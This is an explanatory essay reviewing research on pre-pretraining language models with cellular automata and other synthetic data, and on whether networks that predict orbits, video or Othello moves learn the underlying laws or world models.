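A cellular automaton is a grid or row of cells that all change at the same moment, according to the same local rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a row and each cell is either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is just a list of eight answers. This is Rule 110:

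| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 110 gets its name from its eight answers, which read 01101110, the binary form of 110. Eight answers with two options each allow 2⁸ = 256 rules, or 88 if rules that are equivalent by symmetry count as one.

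Suppose the first row contains a single 1 at its right end, with nothing but 0s beyond the edges. The last cell has the pattern 010 around it, so it stays 1. The cell to its left has 001, so it becomes 1. All the others have 000 and stay 0, so the second row ends in 11. By the same steps, the third row ends in 111. Now the middle one of the three 1s has the pattern 111 and turns into a 0, and the fourth row ends in 1101. The first eight rows are:

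```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
11010111
```

An eight-bit cellular automaton rule can produce a pattern that is hard to guess without working it out. One such rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row.

Most rules produce less interesting behavior than this. Stephen Wolfram sorted them into four classes by what happens after a random start. Class I rules soon make the row uniform, Class II rules settle into simple repeating patterns, Class III rules look chaotic, and Class IV rules, such as Rule 110, produce complex structures. The automata are convenient for testing the proposal because researchers can make a world more or less complicated by changing only its rule.

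### One rule per model

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on different elementary cellular automaton rules. They ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from random starting rows and took windows of 60 steps by 100 cells. Given the rows so far, each model predicted the next row or, in other runs, the row five steps ahead. Every round of training used new random starting rows so that the models couldn't memorise particular rows.

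They then froze the inner layers of each network and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks, so that differences in performance would reflect what the network had learned from the automaton. The tasks included easy puzzles, in which coloured squares changed colour in a fixed order, and hard ones, in which shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. Nearly every network solved the puzzles eventually, so the puzzle score measured speed, calculated as one divided by the number of training rounds needed. The networks also had to predict moves from games between strong chess players, and the best moves in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps.

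The main measure of a world's complexity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct substrings in a sequence. It correlated with the score on every task:

| Task | Score | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Nim | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |

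Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is about half for the easy puzzles but only 15% for the hard puzzles and 19% for chess. Most of the difference between networks on the harder tasks therefore had some other cause.

Networks trained on chaotic or complex rules did better on average than those trained on uniform or periodic ones, and complex (Class IV) rules gave the best results in chess. But some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, led to poor results on the hard puzzles and chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best worlds have intermediate complexity, at the "edge of chaos" between order and disorder. The evidence that performance drops when worlds become too chaotic is weaker than the evidence that it improves with complexity, since it rests largely on a few chaotic rules.

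Their explanation is that chaotic worlds may be too random to predict. This can't be literally true, because under Rule 150 the current row fully determines the next: a cell becomes 1 exactly when an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbors are 1. A more plausible reading is that these worlds contain little structure that this kind of network can find and reuse.

The paper ends with a bolder conjecture, that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. Its main support is a measurement of which past rows the networks used. An automaton has no memory, so a network that has learned the eight answers needs only the current row. Yet networks trained on more complex rules gave more weight to the last ten rows (a correlation of 0.66), and the researchers think this more elaborate solution helps them elsewhere. When the researchers shuffled the order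 of the rows in time, the resulting networks learned the easy puzzles much more slowly, so the networks had benefited from how the rows change over time and not just from the patterns within each row.

These results are far from establishing the conjecture. The networks still needed training on every new task, and learning a colour puzzle in fewer rounds is a very small part of intelligence. It is also awkward for the proposal if the most useful networks are those that did not reduce their world to its simple law.

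Zhang and colleagues compared models of 67,000, 85 million and 708 million parameters. Models needed more data on more complex automata before training levelled off, and on Rule 110 the larger models reached a lower loss with less data. In a pipeline that starts with tiny networks, making the world more complex without enlarging the agents' networks could therefore make learning very slow.

### A new rule in every sequence

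Each of these networks spent its whole training under one unchanging rule, which gradient descent could store in its weights. In the toy pipeline, by contrast, every trial took place in a new box. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used the same idea. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network replaces the table of answers, so a computer can produce new rules by drawing random weights. The procedure was as follows:

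1. Fill a 12-by-12 grid with random colours from a set of ten. The edges wrap around, so every cell has eight neighbours.
2. Draw random weights for a tiny network that looks at a cell and its neighbours and chooses the cell's next colour. The weights then stay fixed for the whole run.
3. Run the automaton and compress the record with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If the compressed file is less than half the size of the original, discard the rule and draw another. This removes worlds that freeze or repeat themselves, since those compress very well.
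4. Cut every grid into 36 two-by-two patches. Ten colours allow 10,000 different patches, and each one becomes a token, the unit that a language model reads. The grids follow one another in a single sequence.
5. Train a language model to predict the next token, scored by log loss.
6. Keep the inner layers, replace the input and output layers, and train the model on text in the usual way.

The network does better if it works out the rule from the first few grids of a sequence and applies it to the rest. Memorising helps little because the next sequence will follow a different rule.

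The automaton phase used 164 million tokens, while the text phase used between 4 and 98 billion. Lee and colleagues measured the result in perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the log loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 14 equally likely tokens. For models with 1.6 billion parameters, the results were:

| Text | Perplexity without automata | Perplexity with automata | Reduction |
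|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 5.7% |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 5.1% |
| Computer code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 4.2% |

On a collection of educational web pages, the reduction in perplexity grew from 4% to 6% as the model grew from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters. The larger model also reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times faster. A 6% reduction is about 0.06 nats per token, which is useful in an expensive training run but a small step towards general intelligence.

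The gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. Among models further trained on school mathematics problems, the share of problems in the GSM8K mathematics test solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the share solved with a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, did not improve significantly. On selected tasks from BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning questions, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one.

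The automata also worked better as a warm-up than text, even when the text warm-up was about ten times as long. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new network trained on text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words often occur together, while one trained on automata has to infer the hidden rule behind each sequence.

Part of what carries over seems to be a way of using earlier information. A language model's attention layers determine which earlier tokens affect the next prediction, and resetting these layers after the automaton phase reduced the gains the most. The researchers also looked for induction heads, parts of the attention layers that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the sequence, an induction head attends to that B when A appears again. The trained networks had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained ones. However, the researchers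 set the threshold for counting a head so that about 1% of heads in untrained networks would pass, and ordinary training on text also produces induction heads.

### Complexity and what a learner can use

The best level of complexity depended on the text the model trained on next. For web pages, automata that gzip could compress to no less than half their size worked best. More complex automata also helped with mathematics. For code, the best automata compressed to 30–40% of their size. Code itself compresses to about 32%, and web pages and mathematics to 60–70%. Lee and colleagues infer that an artificial world should be about as complex as the domain it prepares the model for. Three kinds of text are weak evidence for a general law, but they show that more complex worlds are not always better.

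Unexpectedly, the benefit kept growing with more automaton data when there were only two colours, but peaked at a moderate amount of data when there were ten or fifteen. More colours allow more complicated worlds, but random draws from that larger set may contain fewer worlds from which a model can learn anything useful about text.

Simple rules can produce data from which a learner with limited computing power can learn a lot. In classical information theory, a long run of an automaton contains no more information than its rule and first grid, but this assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Marc Finzi and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure called epiplexity for observers whose computation is limited. As Lee and colleagues explain it, such an observer cannot simulate every cell far ahead, so it has to learn shortcuts, such as tracking a moving shape as a single object and remembering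 what happens when two of these shapes collide.

This also helps explain why more complex worlds are not always more useful for training. Pure noise is hard to compress but contains nothing to learn. A chaotic automaton follows an exact rule, but its output may be almost as useless to a small network as noise. The gzip filter detects frozen worlds but cannot distinguish rich structure from apparent randomness, so designers could not rely on it alone to order graded environments.

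Two other projects trained models on random computations more generally, and both connect this training with Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of programs for a universal computer and concluded that networks could learn general prediction strategies from such data. In *Universal Pre-training by Iterated Random Computation* (2025), Peter Bloem trained models on data from recurrent networks with random weights. According to Lee and colleagues, this helped the models learn faster when he later trained them on other data.

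### Replication and the cost of the first stage

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) have since seriously challenged the automaton result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text, and obtained a gain of 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original. They had to guess some details of the model, which may account for the difference.

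Then they reduced the spread of the input layer's random starting values from 1 to 0.02. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, more than the automata had. When both models started this way, the automata no longer made a measurable difference.

Lee and colleagues had tested a related explanation, that training on automata only gives the network's weights a convenient scale. They gave new models random weights with the same averages and spreads as an automaton-trained model's, and found almost no benefit. So the automata probably do teach the network something more. But a model with better starting weights seems to get the same benefit from text alone, at least when there is plenty of text. One weakness of the replication is that Stern and colleagues did not look for the best amount of automaton data under the new starting weights.

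They did so in a second set of experiments, with a smaller model and different amounts of text. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount of language a person may learn from, automata still helped after the starting weights were tuned. So did a bracket language, an artificial language in which every opening bracket is later closed. With a billion tokens, neither helped a model with the best starting weights. This suggests that simple worlds can teach skills a model would otherwise learn from text, and that these worlds help most when text is scarce.

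Whether training on artificial data is worthwhile depends on what it replaces. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) keeps the amount of text fixed and adds synthetic data, which tests whether that data teaches anything the text does not. Stern and colleagues also ran a stricter test with a fixed amount of computation, so each training step on automata replaced a step on text. In these experiments, models trained partly on artificial data never predicted text better than models trained on text alone. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating that text worked better than using data from any of the artificial worlds. In the largest experiment, an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens did no better when 1% of them came from automata or brackets.

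This second test is more relevant to the proposal, because if agents could train in a rich environment from the start, designers would need a reason to spend time on simple ones first. For language models with a good supply of text, these results give no such reason. The case for simple worlds is better where rich data is scarce, or where an agent can't learn anything in the rich environment until it has some basic skills. Language models don't have the second problem, because even an untrained one can start by learning which letters and words are common.

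The replication also casts doubt on the claim that warming up on automata works better than warming up on text. Between the warm-up and the main training, earlier studies reset the optimiser, the part of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past adjustments. Stern and colleagues found that this reset made the text warm-up less effective, so the earlier comparisons may have put text at a disadvantage.

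### Which skills survive

Perplexity might not reflect a skill that matters for only a few predictions, so Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) also tested their models on ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and language in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. At 3 billion parameters, warming up on automata raised the average score from 49.4 to 50.6, and scores improved on three of four mixtures of training text. A bracket language added 1.3 points. The same number of extra steps on ordinary text made little difference, so the benefit did not come merely from training longer.

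The gain from brackets persisted after 100 billion tokens of text, and a smaller gain remained in a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers did not test automata at either scale. Most of their comparisons rest on a single run, and Stern and colleagues point out that the researchers did not vary the starting weights. Some of the gain might disappear if they did.

Warming up on an artificial task can also make a model worse. When the task was to remove duplicates from a list, the average score fell by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues think the difference lies in whether the task requires looking up a particular earlier position. Brackets do, because each closing bracket has to match an opening one, and so do automata, because a cell's next colour depends on a particular part of the previous grid. To remove duplicates, a model only has to track which items it has already seen. The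 bracket-trained models improved more reliably at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text than they did on tests of grammar. This supports the explanation, but repeating a list is a much narrower skill than the general ability to discover rules.

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) show how much the details of an artificial world matter. They trained small language models on a simulated stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. If we add A and B, remove one item and then add C, the stack contains A and C. The same operations leave B and C in a queue, where the first item added is the first removed.

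After also training on text, models that had started with the stack were better at questions that require several steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. The largest gain was 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a set of such questions, even though the models were no better at predicting text. They improved on questions where each step depends on the last, but not consistently on those that compare separate facts. Models that had started with the queue did worse than models with no warm-up. The stack and queue tasks have almost the same rules, so a general measure of complexity would be unlikely to predict this difference.

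It is less clear how long the effects of early training last. Stern and colleagues found that models began to lose their ability to predict automata as soon as text training started. The same happened after initial training on computer code, although code shares many words with ordinary text. Mixing a small amount of the old data into every later batch prevented the loss but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text. In Shinnick and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the advantage on multi-step questions lasted through billions of tokens of text, and using the early training data in a separate phase worked much better than mixing it with text.

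The two findings are compatible if a model can forget a particular world while keeping a skill it learned there. The pipeline needs the model to keep the skill, whether or not it remembers the world. Moving agents to a richer world changes their data in a similar way, and their score in the new world might not reveal that a skill has been lost, so designers would have to test for the skills they hope to preserve. They would also have to repeat these tests over many stages. The experiments here involve only one move, from an artificial world to text or another task, and text still provides the vocabulary and the facts about our world. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train mostly on synthetic data and add only a small amount of carefully chosen text. In their tests without any text training, learning to predict automata slightly improved text prediction at first, but performance on the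 two tasks later diverged.

### Selection on a small scale

Selection plays only a minor part in these studies. The gzip filter selects worlds, and the researchers select training settings, but no population of agents competes to predict an automaton. *Emergent Models* (Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues, 2026) does use evolutionary search, but its automaton is the learner rather than the world being predicted. In one example, the number 10 is entered as a coloured cell ten places from a fixed origin. The automaton runs until it meets a stopping condition, and the position of the last cell of that colour gives the answer, 20.

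The search can adjust the automaton's rule, its starting state, or both. Some of the resulting systems, with 20 to 300 adjustable numbers, calculate simple arithmetic functions exactly, even for inputs beyond the range they trained on. So selection can sometimes find a general method instead of a table of answers. But the tasks are very simple, and the researchers do not claim that the systems can compete with established methods. The smallest language model in Shinnick and colleagues' main experiments has 135 million parameters, about 450,000 times as many as the largest of these systems, so success at this size is little evidence about whether selection could train a population of such models.

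## Does a model that predicts well learn the laws behind its data?

The automaton experiments suggested that a network can predict its world without learning the law that governs it. Planetary orbits show the problem more clearly, because astronomers found two very different ways to predict them.

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse. Given enough past positions of a planet, anyone can fit the ellipse and continue it. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force,

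F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To predict an orbit this way, one calculates the force at the planet's current position, works out how it changes the planet's velocity, moves the planet a short distance, and repeats.

Newton's law and curve-fitting predict the same positions for a single planet orbiting a steady star, so we can't distinguish them by their errors on such orbits. They disagree when something changes. If the star suddenly lost half its mass while the planet was moving in a circle, Newton's law would predict that the planet had just enough speed to escape, while a curve-fitter would still predict the circle. The proposal needs predictors that work like Newton's law, because its agents have to keep working when they move to new environments.

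### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which kind of predictor a neural network becomes. They simulated 10 million solar systems, encoded the planets' positions as sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

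To find out what the network relied on, they designed an "inductive-bias probe". An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate world model. For orbits, this is the state that Newton's laws use, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent 100 small tasks whose answers depend only on that state, with 100 examples each.
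3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means training it a little further.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits. If the network generalises by state, orbits in similar states should get similar answers in task after task, and orbits in different states should get different ones.
5. Compare the answers with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

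The network did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. Then they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity that its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems:

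| Sample | Implied law |
|---|---|
| True law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't even contain the distance. The oracle's predictions gave the correct law every time.

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and formulas this strange suggest that the network's predictions follow no simple law, rather than five different ones. The test was arguably unfair, because a planet much lighter than its star moves the same way whatever its mass, so positions alone cannot reveal m₁. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two force values from every test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose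 motion depends on both masses. The formula recovered from that network, F ∝ m₁ / exp(r), was still wrong.

### Replies that recover the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network therefore started training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, its internal map of space was badly distorted, and a network can hardly find an inverse-square law without reliable distances.

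They made three changes. They gave the network positions as ordinary numbers, so nearby points had similar representations from the start. They added small random errors to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from its own mistakes instead of predicting a path into the sun. They also varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network could use.

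Newton's method needs only two positions. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a × Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. To fit an ellipse well, by contrast, it helps to have many points. The researchers used linear probes, which try to read a quantity from a network's internal activity as a weighted sum, and measured how much of the variation in each quantity (R²) the probes could account for:

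| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same architecture learned a more Newtonian or a more Keplerian model depending on its context length. The networks with longer contexts also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selection for accurate forecasts would therefore have kept the networks that fitted ellipses and discarded the one that represented the force most precisely.

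The network recovered only part of Newton's law. Every orbit in the data was around a star of the same mass, so the network had to learn how the force depends on position but not on mass. Liu and colleagues' experiments cover too few kinds of network and data to support their conclusion that such a law is impossible to learn without built-in assumptions like theirs.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu does not consider the ellipse-fitting network a failure. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several world models may do equally well when there is only one task. He suggests training on more varied tasks, because fitting ellipses does not help with chaotic motion.

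In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens and varied the masses. They trained networks to predict each planet's position and also report its angular momentum, a measure of motion around the star that stays constant along an undisturbed orbit. Over five training runs, adding angular momentum cut the average squared position error from 0.86 to 0.14. The networks still had difficulty learning the force from a few examples. The score for the force's direction, where 1 means correct and 0 means unrelated, rose only from 0.34 to 0.54 in the best version, and this result comes from a single pretraining run.

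A model's forecasts can also become more accurate while following physical laws less closely. When Christou and colleagues trained a network to keep its internal representation consistent over time, its position error fell from 0.20 to 0.14, but its predicted angular momentum drifted more. In *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), a model approximated the motion of objects, but their energy varied at least 7,500 times as much in its predictions as in the true trajectories. The ratio exaggerates the error because the true energy hardly varies, but measuring only forecast error would not have revealed the problem.

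Networks do recover physical laws when their designers build in more of the mechanics. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) used a network with a separate component for the force between each pair of bodies, and recovered both Newton's law of gravitation and the bodies' masses from 30 years of solar-system data. In *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026), a network with built-in mechanics learned forces from simulated trajectories with an error of about 2%. A transformer can sometimes find a standard method without this help. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer that was trained on oscillators and calculates their motion with the matrix exponential. But these oscillators are among the simplest systems in physics.

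### Physical laws in video

Video models predict much richer data than lists of positions, and researchers hope to use them as training environments for other agents. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, first released in 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of what such models learn. They trained video models of different sizes on recordings of simulated plain two-dimensional shapes that moved steadily, collided or fell.

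The models predicted new videos perfectly when conditions were within the range of the training data. They improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, but failed when conditions were outside the training range. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models copied the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour had the most influence on which example counted as closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. For example, if all the red balls in the training videos moved fast, a model might speed up a slow red ball.

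Today's commercial models are far larger and produce much more convincing videos, but how well they do on physics tests depends on how strict the test is. *WorldModelBench* (2025) uses five yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object floats or passes through another. Leading models score between 4.8 and 5 out of 5 on these, according to the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026). *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) uses more detailed questions, on which OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects, but only 0.69 and 0.68 for physics.

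Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, devised a stricter test. A video of one block sliding down a slope can look right at almost any speed, because viewers don't know the scale or the friction. Two blocks of different masses on identical slopes, however, must arrive together. The benchmark has 529 scenes of this kind covering eight phenomena, including falling, bouncing and swinging. For most of them, the score is

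S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|),

where a and b are two measurements that the law requires to be equal, such as the two arrival times. A perfect match scores 1.

None of the six video models scored above 0.42 overall, and larger models did no better, although all six scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. A score of 0.42 on a single pair of arrival times would mean that one block took almost four times as long as the other. The researchers had already removed videos with the wrong basic motion, such as a dropped object that didn't fall.

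A high score on a coarse test therefore shows that a model avoids obvious mistakes, which it can do without following consistent physical laws. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 laws separately because a single total can hide a failure on one of them. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports that automated judges that look at a video only once give it too much credit for looking plausible.

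These results are weaker evidence about learning from prediction than the controlled experiments, because commercial models also learn from text. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a video only because the prompt described it falling. But an earlier benchmark, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), had models continue recordings of real events, and its results suggest that they may be able to learn certain principles from observation alone.

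### Board states in Othello networks

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and flip the opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves.

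The researchers then trained a probe to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with high accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the internal activity to match a different board, and the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats these interventions as confirmation that the network's representation of the board helps cause its predictions.

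The first probes had to be non-linear, which left some doubt about whether the network represented the board in a simple form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) resolved this by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With that change, a linear probe worked. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe worked even on a network with a single layer.

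Vafa and colleagues' probe gave a less favourable result on the same game. Their networks also predicted legal moves almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the correct legal moves. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A simpler test involved something moving along a line, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares to working out which lily pad a frog is on from its calls of "left", "right" and "stay". The networks' bias towards the true position weakened as the number of positions rose from two to five.

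The two sets of findings are compatible because a network can have an internal representation of the board that affects its moves and still rely on a coarser one when it learns a new task. The partial representation was also useful. Training transformers on moves first raised their accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%.

Another difference between Othello and orbits is that predicting legal moves requires information about much of the board, while a network can continue an orbit without representing the force behind it. Both networks seem to have learned roughly what their predictions required, which suggests that designers should look for environments where predicting well requires learning the underlying law.

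### What favours laws over shortcuts

More data of the same kind is probably not enough. Vafa and colleagues' network was trained on 10 million solar systems, but they all posed the same problem, so one shortcut could work for all of them. Adding collisions, thrown objects and groups of three stars would keep Newton's laws while making it much harder to predict well just by fitting ellipses. Designers would then have to score agents separately on each kind of environment, because with a single average, an agent could make up for failing on chaotic motion by being slightly more accurate on ordinary orbits. So far, this approach is more a reasonable inference from the failures than a tested remedy.

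The evidence is better for limiting what a network can use, since shortening the context produced the clearest representation of force. But the experiment limited memory, so it provides little evidence about whether smaller networks in general would find laws. Selection alone would not produce such a limit, because networks with longer memories predicted better. Designers would have to impose it or penalize memory use in the score. The right limit also depends on the task. Liu notes that forces act from moment to moment, while a video model needs a long memory to keep its scenes consistent.

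Interventions produce cases that may never appear in passive observation. Someone who watches only undisturbed orbits cannot tell Kepler's method from Newton's, but an agent that can push a planet will soon see it leave the ellipse that Kepler's method predicts. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as an open question whether a world model can be learned from video alone or requires interaction. In the pipeline, designers could push objects at random or let the agents push them, then score forecasts of what happens next. Agents that must act also have a reason to model the consequences of their actions, and some theorems link competent action to having a world model.

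Researchers can also intervene inside the agents, as they did with Othello. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) offers a method for testing whether a network represents a law and uses it across the full range where the law holds. Its example is the Doppler effect in radar, where the change in frequency is proportional to speed. Such tests would be too slow to run on every agent in a large population, but designers could run them on a few survivors. The tests also work only for laws the designers already know, so they can check whether an agent has learned a simulator's physics but can't guide it to undiscovered laws.

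The choice of test can change which agent survives. In Christou and colleagues' experiments, the network with the lowest error on ordinary orbits used the relative positions and motions of pairs of bodies. A different network did best on very elongated orbits and much longer forecasts, but selection on ordinary orbits would have discarded it. The elongated orbits were still within the training range, so a stricter test would use masses, speeds or distances absent from the training data.

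The pipeline would therefore need to hold back some conditions at every stage and select agents by their results on those conditions. The conditions would have to change each round, like the unseen games in Llopart's plan.

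## Does selecting accurate predictors yield agents that can act?

Suppose that tests on held-back conditions work, and the surviving agents predict well because they have learned the laws of their worlds. They still have to turn their predictions into actions. Three claims about this step are easy to confuse:

- An agent that acts competently must have a world model.
- An agent with a good world model will act competently.
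- Selection favours agents with accurate world models.

Researchers have proved versions of the claim that competence requires a model. The proposal depends more on the other two claims, because selection for accuracy comes first and is supposed to produce competence.

### Why competent agents must have a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who watches a sufficiently capable agent choose between goals can work out how its environment behaves. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which one it is in. At each step the agent takes one of at least two actions, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities.

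The agent receives its history and a goal. A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 50% of the time, a competent agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

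The proof works out an agent's model of the world from its choices. For example, suppose a robot pushes a ball onto a shelf, and the ball stays there 70% of the time. A researcher tells the robot to push the ball 100 times and lets it choose, with its first move, whether at most r successes or more than r will count as a win. If r is 50, a good agent chooses "more than 50", and if r is 90, it chooses "at most 90". As the researcher raises r from zero, a perfect agent switches at 70. The switching point gives the probability of success, even if nobody built a component for estimating probabilities into the robot. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

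An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate P̂ can differ from the true probability P by up to

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the ball, where P = 0.7, this gives the following maximum errors in percentage points:

| | Depth n = 101 | Depth n = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| δ = 0.9 | 20 | 2.0 |

An agent that pursues very long goals must have an accurate model even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect agent would. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, then at a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1 the permitted error is almost five times the event's probability, so an agent could meet the standard without knowing that the event is possible.

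Agents with one-step goals don't need a model, because they only have to know which action is most likely to work. Given two buttons, such an agent would press the same one whether they worked 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that in this case even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the actual probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. However, the theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

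### What the tasks require an agent to know

Real agents rarely see everything that matters. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the results to agents that see only part of their environment, choose partly at random and perform well only on average. Its agents bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions.

Suppose a robot has seen someone put a cup in a cupboard on one day and take it out on another. The closed cupboard looks the same on both days, but the chance that a cup is inside is 90% on the first day and 10% on the second. If the robot's memory does not distinguish the two days, it has to bet the same way on both. Always betting on the cup is best on the first day, but on the second it wins only a ninth as often as the best bet. On average, the robot wins 44% less often than it could have, and no other way of betting reduces that loss. To do well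 on such bets, the robot therefore needs a memory that distinguishes the two days.

Simple bets do not show how confident an agent is, though. An agent that gives rain a probability of 60% and one that gives it 90% will both bet on rain. To tell them apart, a researcher can offer each a choice between betting on rain and entering a lottery with a 75% chance of winning. The first agent should take the lottery, and the second should bet on rain. Nayebi proves that a range of such lotteries recovers the agents' actual probabilities. More generally, he points out that no theorem can show that an agent must track differences that its tasks never test.

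An agent can perform a single fixed task perfectly while knowing very little about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much information the best policy for one reward provides about an environment, if all environments are equally likely beforehand. In bits, this is the number of states times log₂ of the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

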